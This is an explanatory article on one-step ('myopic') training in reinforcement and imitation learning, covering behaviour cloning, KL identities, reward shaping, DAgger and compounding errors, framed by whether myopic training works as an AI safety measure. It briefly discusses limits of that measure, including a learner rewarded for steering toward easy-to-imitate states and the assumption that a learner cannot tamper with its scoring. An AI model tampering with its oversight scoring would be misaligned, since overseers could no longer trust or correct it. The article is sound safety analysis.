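# Training on one step at a time with targets that already look far ahead

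## One-step losses and the places foresight can come from

Many machine-learning systems learn a long task, such as playing a game or writing a page of text, from a one-step loss, a score that compares the system's output at each step with a target and gives no credit for what happens later. A system trained this way can still learn behaviour whose benefits come many steps later, if the process that produced the targets took later consequences into account. Large language models are first trained this way, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text whose human authors often knew where the paragraph was going. This matters for AI safety because some researchers hope that short-sighted training will yield systems that make no long-range plans of their own.

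Suppose two chess learners are each trained with a loss that covers a single move. The first earns points for the immediate payoff of each move, such as five for capturing a rook or nine for a queen, so it will take material even when doing so allows checkmate. The second learns to predict a grandmaster's next move from the grandmaster's recorded games. If it learns well, it will give up a pawn for an attack that comes ten moves later, because the grandmaster did.

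In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) built something close to the imitator. They fine-tuned an image-generating model on pictures of chess puzzles, each paired with the next move of the solution. In one puzzle outside the training set, White could capture an undefended rook at once. The model instead offered White's queen, which drove the black king into the corner. It then offered the queen again, luring a black rook onto a square where White's rook could capture it with checkmate. Each move came from a separate call to the model, with no search and no picture of the positions to come. On sacrifice puzzles, the model found the right move on a single try 46.3% of the time, against 16.4% for a program that copied the move from the most similar training position. Memory of near-identical boards therefore explains only part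 of the model's success.

### The vocabulary of rewards

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

- A state is the situation at the moment of choice: the position on the board, or, for someone running errands, their place in town, the time and what remains on the list.
- An action is one choice in a state, such as a single chess move or setting off for the post office.
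- A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A player who castles seven times in ten in some position, and otherwise pushes a pawn, has a policy for that position.
- A reward is the number that arrives after a single action, say 5 for a captured rook or 1 for a posted parcel.
- The return is the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode (the game, or the afternoon of errands). Suppose that pieces carry their usual points, that losing one costs the same points, and that checkmate earns 100. The queen sacrifice above then earns 0, −9 and 105 over its three moves (the last one captures a rook and gives checkmate), a return of 96.
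- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9 the sacrifice is worth 0 − 8.1 + 85.05 = 76.95. At γ = 0 it is worth nothing, and taking the rook for 5 points looks better.
- The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from it: the average over the opponent's replies, other chance events and the policy's own later choices. If only winning counts, and counts 1, a position that a player goes on to win 70% of the time has a value of 0.7.
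- The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after a given action in that state. In the same position a sacrifice might win 90% of the time and a safe capture 50%, which gives action values of 0.9 and 0.5.
- The advantage, A(s, a), is the action value minus the value. A player who tosses a coin between those two moves has a value of 0.7, so the sacrifice has an advantage of +0.2 and the capture −0.2.

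Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected return. Myopic training never reinforces an action for rewards that come at later steps, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write the myopic policy as one that picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward.

An action value is assigned to one action in one state, but it includes the rewards expected afterwards. If a learner with γ = 0 receives action values as its rewards, its loss covers only one step while its targets still account for later rewards. This is why copying an optimal planner and optimizing the planner's objective can lead to the same behaviour.

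A target can also be a move instead of a number. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16, which searches through possible continuations, to label positions from 10 million online games. The paper trained transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models, on three kinds of label: the value of the position, the value of each legal move, and the engine's best move. Learning to predict the best move is behaviour cloning, the supervised learning of a policy from recorded states and a demonstrator's actions. For all three kinds of label, Stockfish had finished searching a position before the transformer was trained on it.

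### Measuring the distance from a teacher

For behaviour cloning, Ruoss and colleagues use the loss −log P(a | s), where a is the engine's move and P(a | s) is the probability the learner gives it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.61 when the learner gives that move a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5, and zero at 1.

A teacher may vary its choice in the same position. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Averaging the loss over the teacher's choices gives the cross-entropy, −Σ p(a) log q(a). Even a perfect copy does not bring this to zero, because the teacher's own variability (its entropy) remains. Subtracting that entropy leaves the KL divergence:

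KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions is zero only when the two are equal. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers this divergence by the same amount.

The order of the two distributions matters. Forward KL, the formula above, puts the teacher first and averages over the teacher's choices. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), puts the student first and averages over the student's. Suppose there are only two sensible plans in a position, attacking and trading queens:

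| Teacher (attack / trade) | Student (attack / trade) | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the middle row, the student has nearly dropped one of the teacher's two plans. If it dropped the plan completely, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only 0.69. In the bottom row, the student gives half its probability to a plan the teacher almost never chooses, and reverse KL is larger. A student too small to match its teacher everywhere will therefore tend to cover all of the teacher's behaviors under forward KL, but only some of them under reverse KL.

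The data requirements differ too. Recorded games are enough to lower forward KL, but reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's own choices, so the teacher must remain available.

### What "myopic" can describe

Writers on AI safety apply the word "myopic" to the loss, the target and the learner's internal reasoning. A loss is myopic if credit stops at the current step. A target is myopic if the process that produced it did not account for later consequences. Myopic internal reasoning, usually called "myopic cognition", is directed only at the current step. Each of the three can change without the others changing.

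Foresight can come from the training target. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer design on two sorts of chess data. One version, Maia-3, learned to predict the moves that people played in fast online games, and it matches the human move in 57.1% of test positions. Another learned to predict how a search engine had divided its simulated continuations among the possible moves, and it added over 100 rating points to the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Both versions learned one position at a time. If the recorded players had all been beginners who capture every undefended piece, the same kind of loss would have trained the model to do the same.

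A first move that depends on a long continuation can be the target whether the loss covers one move or several. Razlighi and colleagues also trained a video model on puzzle solutions with a loss that covers up to eight half-moves at once, including the opponent's replies. This model found the next move in 56.4% of puzzles, compared with 56.0% for the one-move model. The two started from different pretrained networks, so the small difference is weak evidence about which loss is better, though predicting several moves together did help under an equal training budget.

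Internal reasoning is the hardest of the three to observe, and the one that people most often infer from the other two. A lookup table that returns the recorded move from the most similar stored position has far-sighted targets but does not look ahead. The one Razlighi and colleagues tested found the best move in 18.6% of puzzles. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports look-ahead inside Leela's move-choosing network, which takes in a position and outputs move probabilities in one pass. The researchers altered the network's internal activity one board square at a time. Altering the square where the player's following move would land (two half-moves after the current choice) sharply cut the odds of the correct move, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Altering even the most sensitive of the unrelated squares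 had a much smaller effect. A simple classifier reading the network's activity also predicted that future move with 92% accuracy. The study used puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, which favours finding look-ahead. The result therefore shows that such reasoning can arise, but not that it drives every move.

The mismatch also occurs in reverse. Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3, predicts the moves of players at a chosen skill level, including their blunders. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) examined positions where the model blunders at a low setting and plays the best move at a high one. Classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in its internal activity about equally well at every setting. Retraining only the final output layer raised best-move accuracy at the lowest setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. Recognizing a threat is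 not the same as planning, and the retraining used the best moves as labels. Still, the network had the knowledge to avoid short-sighted errors even though its training targets were full of them.

Even a next-token loss can train a transformer to prepare for later tokens. The transformer stores what it computes at each token and uses it at later positions. Training adds up the losses at all positions, so an error at token 50 can adjust what the network computes at token 10. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use "pre-caching" to mean computing something now only because it will help later. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that features useful for the current token happen to be useful later too. To tell the two apart, they blocked the training signal from later tokens to earlier ones. They call this myopic training, a narrower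 use of the term than setting γ to zero. On an artificial task that rewards preparation, the blocked model did at best modestly better than always answering zero, while the ordinary model came close to solving it. On ordinary text, blocking the signal hurt small models only a little, but the harm grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another source of foresight in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one token also appears at others where it has no immediate use. How far ahead a model looks seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on next-token prediction encoded mainly the next few tokens on artificial grammars, but much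 more distant tokens on path-finding problems.

During training on recorded text, a model gains nothing by steering toward text that is easier to predict, because the next word in the file stays the same whatever the model predicts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness and points out that it weakens once the training data include text that models wrote.

### Where the foresight comes from

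Targets contain foresight when they record what people did with a later goal in mind. Search programs add foresight by trying out continuations before recommending a move. Recorded outcomes can add it after the fact by showing which past attempts ended well, and learned critics (networks that estimate value or advantage) can extend those labels to individual actions. A model already trained on long-run rewards can pass foresight on by writing text for a smaller model to copy or by grading the smaller model's work. An overseer can also rate how useful an action looks for the future before anyone sees the outcome.

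How much a learner gets from any of these sources depends partly on who or what did the looking ahead. A model that imitates a grandmaster inherits the grandmaster's blind spots, and one that imitates Stockfish inherits whatever the engine missed in the 50 milliseconds it had for each move.

A learner can train on off-policy data, which are states someone else visited, or on-policy data, which are states from its own play. Grandmaster games are off-policy data and rarely contain the positions that follow a beginner's blunder, so a learner that imitates them can make a mistake and reach a position where it has few examples to follow. On-policy data cover the learner's own mistakes, but they require a teacher who can say what to do in those positions.

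The one-step loss sets γ to zero, so a win on move 30 cannot directly reinforce a trap that the learner set on move 10. This limits what training can discover by trial and error.

Even with a one-step loss, if the teacher set traps, the targets contain them and the learner can pick them up one move at a time. Farquhar and colleagues advocate short-sighted optimization as a safety measure, but they acknowledge that agents trained this way can still follow policies that work over long horizons.

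## Copying an optimal planner and optimizing its objective

In a two-step game, the player's only decision is whether to take 1 point, which ends the game, or wait and get nothing on the first step. A player who waits reaches the second step, where the only action is to collect 10 points and end the game.

| Action | Reward | Optimal action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 1 | −9 |
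| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Collect (after waiting) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s when every later choice is the best available. The optimal state value, V*(s), is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

A learner with a discount factor of zero that trains on the rewards will take, because taking gives 1 and waiting gives 0. If the same learner receives the optimal action values as its rewards, it waits, because taking gives 1 and waiting gives 10. A planner that works backwards from the end of the game also waits, and so does a learner that clones the planner's recorded choices, even if it never sees a score. Both of the learners that wait have a loss that covers only one step.

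The planner's choice still depends on its own discount factor, γ. Waiting is worth 10γ and taking the point is worth 1, so the planner waits only if γ is above 0.1. With a lower γ, it would take the point, and so would its clone.

### Why one step is enough

The same holds in games of any length. Let a student play from a starting state s₀, and write sₖ and aₖ for the state and action at step k. The return it gives up, compared with the best possible, is

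V*(s₀) − student's expected return = expected sum over k of γᵏ [V*(sₖ) − Q*(sₖ, aₖ)]

To see why, note that Q*(sₖ, aₖ) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. Substitute this into the brackets and add up the steps. Each V* then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for V*(s₀). What remains is V*(s₀) minus the student's discounted rewards. (This needs bounded rewards, and either γ below 1 or episodes of limited length.)

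No bracket can be negative, because V* is the largest Q* in its state. A student that always picks the action with the highest Q* makes every bracket zero, so no policy has a higher return. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove an equivalent formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. In the example, a student that waits with probability 0.9 loses 9 points in one game out of ten, so its average return is 9.1, 0.9 below the best.

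The formula also implies that a student loses at most 2ε at each step if its estimates of Q* are all within ε of the true values. In the two-step game, it still waits as long as both estimates are within 4 points.

### Turning approval into reward

The argument also runs in the other direction. Suppose an overseer assigns an approval score M(s, a) to every action in every state, by whatever method. Define a reward

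R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the last term is zero if the episode has ended. The optimal action values for R have to satisfy

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

If M replaces Q, the two maxima cancel and the equation holds. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1 or episodes have limited length, so M is the optimal action-value function for R. A learner that picks the most approved action at each step therefore behaves like one that maximizes R over the long run.

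If the approval scores are the action values in the table, the conversion gives back the original rewards of 1, 0 and 10. If the overseer instead scores waiting at 3 and leaves the other scores alone, the reward for waiting becomes 3 − 10 = −7, and the reward for collecting is still 10. Waiting then has a return of −7 + 10 = 3, which is higher than the alternative's return of 1, so both learners wait. Few people would think to penalize waiting by 7 points, but the reward is mathematically valid.

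Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not by itself rule out any behaviour that long-run rewards could produce. But the conversion works even if the overseer picks the scores at random, so the existence of an equivalent reward is not evidence that approval training produces a recognizable long-range goal. Whether it does depends on how the overseer chooses the scores. The conversion also assumes that the learner can't tamper with the scoring.

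The two kinds of training can also differ greatly in difficulty. With M, the learner gets its 10 as soon as it waits, whereas with R it has to discover that a step with no reward leads to one with a large reward, and then credit the earlier choice.

Both directions are closely related to potential-based reward shaping, a standard way of adding hints to a reward without changing what is optimal. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), which can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the episode, and replaces the reward r with

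r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The added terms cancel over a whole episode, except for −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect.

If the potential is V*, the shaped reward is on average exactly the advantage. In the example, taking now has a shaped reward of −9, while waiting and collecting each have 0. The two plans still differ in return by 9 points, but the difference now appears at the first step, where a learner with a discount factor of zero can respond to it. Far-sighted action values are therefore an extreme case of shaping, in which the added terms account for all future reward. The approval conversion reverses this shaping. If m(s) is the highest approval in state s, shaping M(s, a) − m(s) with the potential −m(s) gives R.

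### The exact cost of an imperfect copy

A clone learns from the teacher's action probabilities, but so far the teacher has always taken the best action. Reverse KL divergence is infinite whenever the clone gives some probability to an action that the teacher never takes. For the divergence to be finite, something must make the teacher vary its choices.

An entropy bonus supplies one. At each step the player earns an extra −t log π(a | s), where π is its own policy and t, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Unlikely choices earn more, so on average the bonus is t times the entropy of the policy in that state. The best policy under this combined score, here called p, satisfies three equations:

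Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) = t log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / t)

p(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / t)

The sum is over actions. V is a "soft" maximum of the Q values, slightly above the largest when one action is clearly best. At temperature 1, the teacher in the two-step game has V = 10.0001 at the start and waits with probability 0.99988.

Let q be the student's policy. Taking logarithms in the third equation gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + t log p(a | s). Combined with the first equation, this means that, averaged over the next state, the reward is

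r(s, a) = V(s) − γV(s′) + t log p(a | s)

The student's score for the step also includes its own bonus, −t log q(a | s). Its total is therefore

V(s) − γV(s′) − t log [q(a | s) / p(a | s)]

Over an episode the V terms cancel as before and leave V(s₀), which is the teacher's expected score. Averaging the log ratio over the student's choices turns it into the reverse KL divergence. The result is

teacher's score − student's score = t × expected sum over k of γᵏ KL(q ‖ p) at sₖ

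where the expectation is over the states the student visits. Mei and colleagues prove this identity as well. Because it is an equality, it works in both directions. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to bound how far a policy's choices are from the best ones for a new task, given a bound on its shortfall in score.

Take the student that waits with probability 0.9, again at temperature 1. It earns 9.1 points on average plus an entropy bonus of 0.325, for a score of 9.425. The teacher's score is 10.0001, so the shortfall is 0.575. The divergence gives the same number:

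0.9 log(0.9 / 0.99988) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.00012) ≈ −0.095 + 0.670 = 0.575

The second step adds nothing, since there is only one action to choose. At a temperature of 0.1 the shortfall is 0.87, and as the temperature falls to zero it approaches the 0.9 points of lost reward.

Ordinary behaviour cloning instead minimizes forward KL in states that the teacher visited. For the same student, this forward KL is only about 0.10. A student whose cloning loss is close to its minimum can therefore lose more return than one would expect from that loss.

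### What zero loss implies

When the divergence is exactly zero, its direction no longer matters. KL divergence is never negative, so the sum in the identity can be zero only if the student matches the teacher in every state the student reaches. The student's score then equals the teacher's. Zero forward divergence in the teacher's states gives the same result. The student and teacher start in the same state and choose with the same probabilities, so they are equally likely to reach each next state, where their probabilities match again, and so on to the end.

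This assumes that the loss covers everything the teacher might do. The teacher in the example takes the point about once in 8,100 games, so a file of 1,000 recorded games will usually not include one where it does. A student can therefore fit the file perfectly without matching the teacher's probabilities. A zero loss also doesn't show whether the student itself plans.

In practice, students are often too small, or have too little information, to match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the second step now has two buttons, one that adds 10 points and one that subtracts 20, and their positions vary at random. The teacher's input includes the button labels, but the student's doesn't. The student's best policy at this step is to press each button half the time, which gives an average of −5 points and a divergence from the teacher of about 14.3.

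If the student minimizes the divergence at each step separately, it matches the teacher at the start, where matching is easy, so it waits and then has to guess. If it minimizes the sum over all steps, it takes the 1 point almost every time. This adds a divergence of about 9 at the start but avoids the 14.3 that would follow if it waited.

| What the student minimizes | Usual first action | Sum of divergences | Average points |
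|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | Wait | 14.3 | −5 |
| The whole sum | Take | 9.0 | about 1 |

Minimizing the whole sum is a form of reinforcement learning, in which later divergences count against earlier actions. This can teach a student to avoid situations it can't handle, but it also rewards the student for moving toward states where the teacher is easy to imitate, whether or not those states are desirable. Training each step separately creates no such incentive, but it lets the student follow an expert into situations the student can't handle. If the student could match the teacher in every state, it would bring all the terms to zero at once, and it wouldn't matter which method was used.

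### The same identity in text

An ordinary language model chooses one token at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. An energy-based model instead scores each complete response and gives it a probability proportional to e raised to that score.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that each kind of model can be converted exactly into the other. Suppose the score of a response is a sum of token scores r. The matching next-token model uses

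Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a)

where V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the possible next tokens, and is left out after the token that ends the response. This is the equation for the teacher with an entropy bonus, at temperature 1 and without discounting. To go back, one subtracts V from Q, which is the approval conversion with a soft maximum in place of the ordinary one.

In the two-step game, if "take" is a response with score 1 and "wait, collect" is a response with score 10, the energy-based model gives "wait, collect" probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e¹) = 0.99988. In the next-token model, the first token is "wait" with the same probability.

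Converting next-token scores to response scores takes work proportional to the length of the response. The reverse conversion takes far more computation because it requires a sum over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

Training on examples avoids this calculation, because the statistics of human text already reflect how its writers planned ahead. Blondel and colleagues show that the next-token loss and the whole-response loss have the same minimum, provided the models can represent any function. They tested this on tiny synthetic languages where they could calculate every probability. Models trained with each loss reached the same loss value, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training.

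The result bears on Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 criticism that next-token training is inherently short-sighted and so leads to failures of planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best solution to the training problem does look ahead, and that the difficulty is in reaching it. This is convincing about the objective, but an actual model sees only the preceding text and has to estimate the combined value of all possible continuations. The proof does not show that training will find a good estimate.

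If every next-token score is within ε of the correct one, the divergence between the two models over responses of up to T tokens is at most 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, this bound is 20, which is too loose to guarantee much. The actual divergence may be far smaller.

Reinforcement learning on text leads to the same kind of target. Developers commonly train a language model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model they started with. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e raised to its reward. This policy is an energy-based model, and maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the student's reverse KL divergence from it. By the same identity as in the two-step game, the divergence over whole responses equals the sum of the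 divergences at each token, averaged over text that the student writes.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) apply the same equations to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They show that the scores a language model computes for its next token are always the optimal action values, with an entropy bonus, for some reward on tokens. They then checked whether feedback on whole answers had taught a model which tokens mattered. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The rewards implied by the trained model's probabilities singled out both errors. This is a single example, which the paper treats as qualitative.

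Their search experiment is more informative. If a model's probabilities already include future reward, then searching for a likely answer is also searching for a highly rewarded one. Keeping the five most likely partial answers at each step, instead of one, raised by 10–15% the rate at which the model's summaries beat the ones people had preferred. Searching more widely made the summaries much longer and worse. The probabilities contained useful information about future reward, but a wider search also found answers that they overrated.

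### Where the equivalence stops

The proofs compare a student and a teacher in one environment, with one reward and complete knowledge of the teacher's choices. Outside those conditions, the student and teacher can behave very differently.

Recorded games don't cover some states. Suppose a third action at the start leads to a side room, from which a player can still return and wait. A planner that always waits never enters the room, so its recordings don't show how to leave. The planner could still work out the way back from there, but a clone's behaviour would depend on how it generalizes. A clone's mistakes can lead it into such states, so cloning errors can grow with the length of a task.

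A change in the payoff has a similar effect. If the 10 points drop to 0 after training, a planner that knows about the change recalculates and takes the 1 point. The clone keeps waiting and gets nothing. So do a learner that still uses the old action values and an ordinary reinforcement learning policy whose training stopped before the change. More reinforcement learning in the new game would correct the policy, but more cloning from the old recordings would not correct the clone. A clone could adapt if it saw the payoff before choosing and its recordings included games with different payoffs, because it would then have copied how the planner responds to the payoff.

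A clone also keeps its teacher's mistakes. If a careless teacher takes the point in one game out of five, its average return is 8.2, and so is a perfect clone's. A learner that optimizes the true reward can reach 10. The KL identity still holds for the careless teacher, but with a different reward. With the entropy bonus, any policy p that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward t log p(a | s), so copying a flawed teacher is the same as optimizing a reward under which its flaws are correct.

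That reward is one of many that fit the same behaviour. A planner that always waits might be facing a payoff of 2, 10 or 1,000, or it might be rewarded for the waiting itself and not for the points. If the teacher has an entropy bonus and a known temperature, its probabilities also show that waiting is worth 9 more than taking. They do not show whether the extra value comes from the first step or the second, since shaping can move it between them. If the temperature is unknown, the probabilities do not show the size of that difference either, because doubling the temperature and all the rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged.

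Language models have the same ambiguity. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the next-token scores in a given context leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but alters the reward those scores imply.

Matched behaviour therefore does not determine a goal. A student whose goal is the 10 points and a student whose goal is to wait can have identical training records and zero loss. Once the payoff drops to 0, the first has a reason to take the 1, while the second still waits. The mathematics also doesn't show that a language model has a goal at all, because even a network with random weights computes the optimal action values for some reward.

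## Human demonstrators and errors that build up

Some of the earliest behaviour cloning systems copied people. Such a system trains on recordings of what a person observed and did. Once it takes over, its own actions affect what it observes next, and training on the recordings doesn't prepare it for that.

### From a van to Minecraft

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a three-layer network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took input from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on simulated images of roads. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that a later version learned in under five minutes to drive the van from a human driver's responses. It learned to drive on single-lane and multi-lane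 roads, including some that were unpaved or had no lane markings. A driver who starts to turn when a bend comes into view has already looked ahead, so the recorded steering contains foresight, but only a few seconds of it.

Three decades later, OpenAI applied the same method to a much longer task. In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials to make tools, which give access to better materials. Many Minecraft videos are available online, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a labelling network. The network infers each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting an action in advance, and it got 90.6% of keypresses right. It then labelled about 70,000 hours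 of online video. A second network, with half a billion parameters, learned to predict each labelled action from the past frames alone, at 20 actions per second of play.

| Training | Most advanced item made | Time a skilled player needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on 70,000 hours of online video | Crafting table | 50 seconds (970 actions) |
| The same, then cloning on players building a house | Stone tools | 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) |
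| Cloning on online video, then on videos of early play, then reinforcement learning | Diamond pickaxe | Over 20 minutes (24,000 actions) |

Cloning alone produced sequences of thousands of actions, but not reliably. After training on the online videos, the model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Accumulated mistakes are one possible reason. Another is that the model copied a mixture of everything people do in Minecraft videos, and nobody could tell it to make a crafting table.

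The cloned model made a diamond pickaxe only after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each item along the way. It then succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal. Reinforcement learning that started from a random model instead of the cloned one earned almost no reward, because collecting a single log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, which random play will practically never produce.

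The one-step loss was a poor guide to how well the model played. On the paid players' recordings, which this model had not trained on, the loss began to rise after seven passes through the training data. But the model's play did not noticeably decline, and versions from later in training were better starting points for further cloning.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating laps driven by a human expert. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all much alike and the expert was rarely in trouble, so the controller had few examples of how to get back when it drifted toward the edge.

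The same paper reports a similar failure in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone sometimes got stuck against one because no recording showed how to jump from that position.

Cloning minimizes errors in the demonstrator's states, but the lost return depends on errors in the student's own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how far apart these can be. Suppose a clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits, and each step of the task has a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

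clone's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

For an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is the highest cost possible, so the bound provides no guarantee.

Suppose the clone has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and can never recover from one. Every step from the first mistake onward then counts as one error. The square comes from the fact that a longer task gives the clone both more chances to make that first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterwards.

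| Steps in the task | Expected cost if each mistake affects one step | Expected cost if the clone never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

When the task lengthens from 10 steps to 100, a clone that can't recover from errors loses about seventy times as many steps. Beyond 100 steps, the loss grows more slowly than the bound, because the clone can't lose more steps than the task has.

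### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

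Each training example still covers a single step, but the examples now include the edge of the track. After 15 rounds, the kart trained with DAgger no longer fell off.

The bound on the extra cost becomes uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learners visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 3, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds about 3. If a mistake can't be repaired, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T² again.

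The bound also assumes that some policy available to the learner does well in all the states the learner has visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that this is different from a guarantee for a finite amount of data. The practical drawback is the time the expert spends labeling every state. In later variants, the expert labels only unfamiliar or risky states, or takes control when the learner struggles. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades text that the student model writes, derives from DAgger.

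The same problem occurs on a small scale in handwriting recognition. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. When training always supplied the correct previous letter, the program identified 83.6% of letters. When they used DAgger, which supplied its own guesses instead, it identified 85.5%.

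### When the horizon drops out

For more than a decade, the T² bound was a standard argument against plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the bound is often too pessimistic for cloning with the usual logarithmic loss, −log P(a | s).

Their result concerns trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. It measures the gap between student and demonstrator with the squared Hellinger distance. For each trajectory, this takes the difference between the square root of its probability under the student and the square root of its probability under the demonstrator, and squares it. The distance is the sum of these squares over all trajectories. It is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they have no trajectory in common.

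Let Π be the set of policies that the student could learn, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of recorded trajectories. If Π contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

The bound on the distance does not depend on the number of steps in a trajectory. With a million possible policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.0034. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the clone's return is lower than the demonstrator's by at most 4R times the distance, where R is the largest possible total reward. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the clone's chance of winning is at most about 1.3 percentage points below the demonstrator's.

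The proof has two main ideas. First, apart from the environment's own randomness, the logarithmic losses over a recording add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would produce the whole recording, so minimizing the one-step losses is the same as fitting the distribution of complete trajectories. Second, the student and demonstrator are in the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in a game is the same whichever of them is playing, so an error measured on the demonstrator's games carries over to the student's games without an extra factor of T.

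This is compatible with the older bound, which starts from an error rate rather than a number of recordings. A 1% error rate might come from mistakes scattered over most games, or from one game in a hundred in which every move is wrong. Scattered mistakes do the most damage, but they would appear in 63% of 100-step recordings, so training on a few dozen games would rule out a policy that makes them. Concentrated mistakes are harder to detect, but they spoil only one game in a hundred. The T² bound combines the damage done by scattered mistakes with the difficulty of detecting concentrated ones.

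### What the result assumes

The most demanding assumption is that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. This excludes a student that is too small or has less information than the demonstrator. If the student can only match the demonstrator to within some error rate at each step, the horizon factor can return. The kart and Mario experiments probably both fall outside the theorem for this reason. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and such a function is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering. In Mario, the demonstrator was a planner with access to the game's internal state, while the clone saw only features of the screen.

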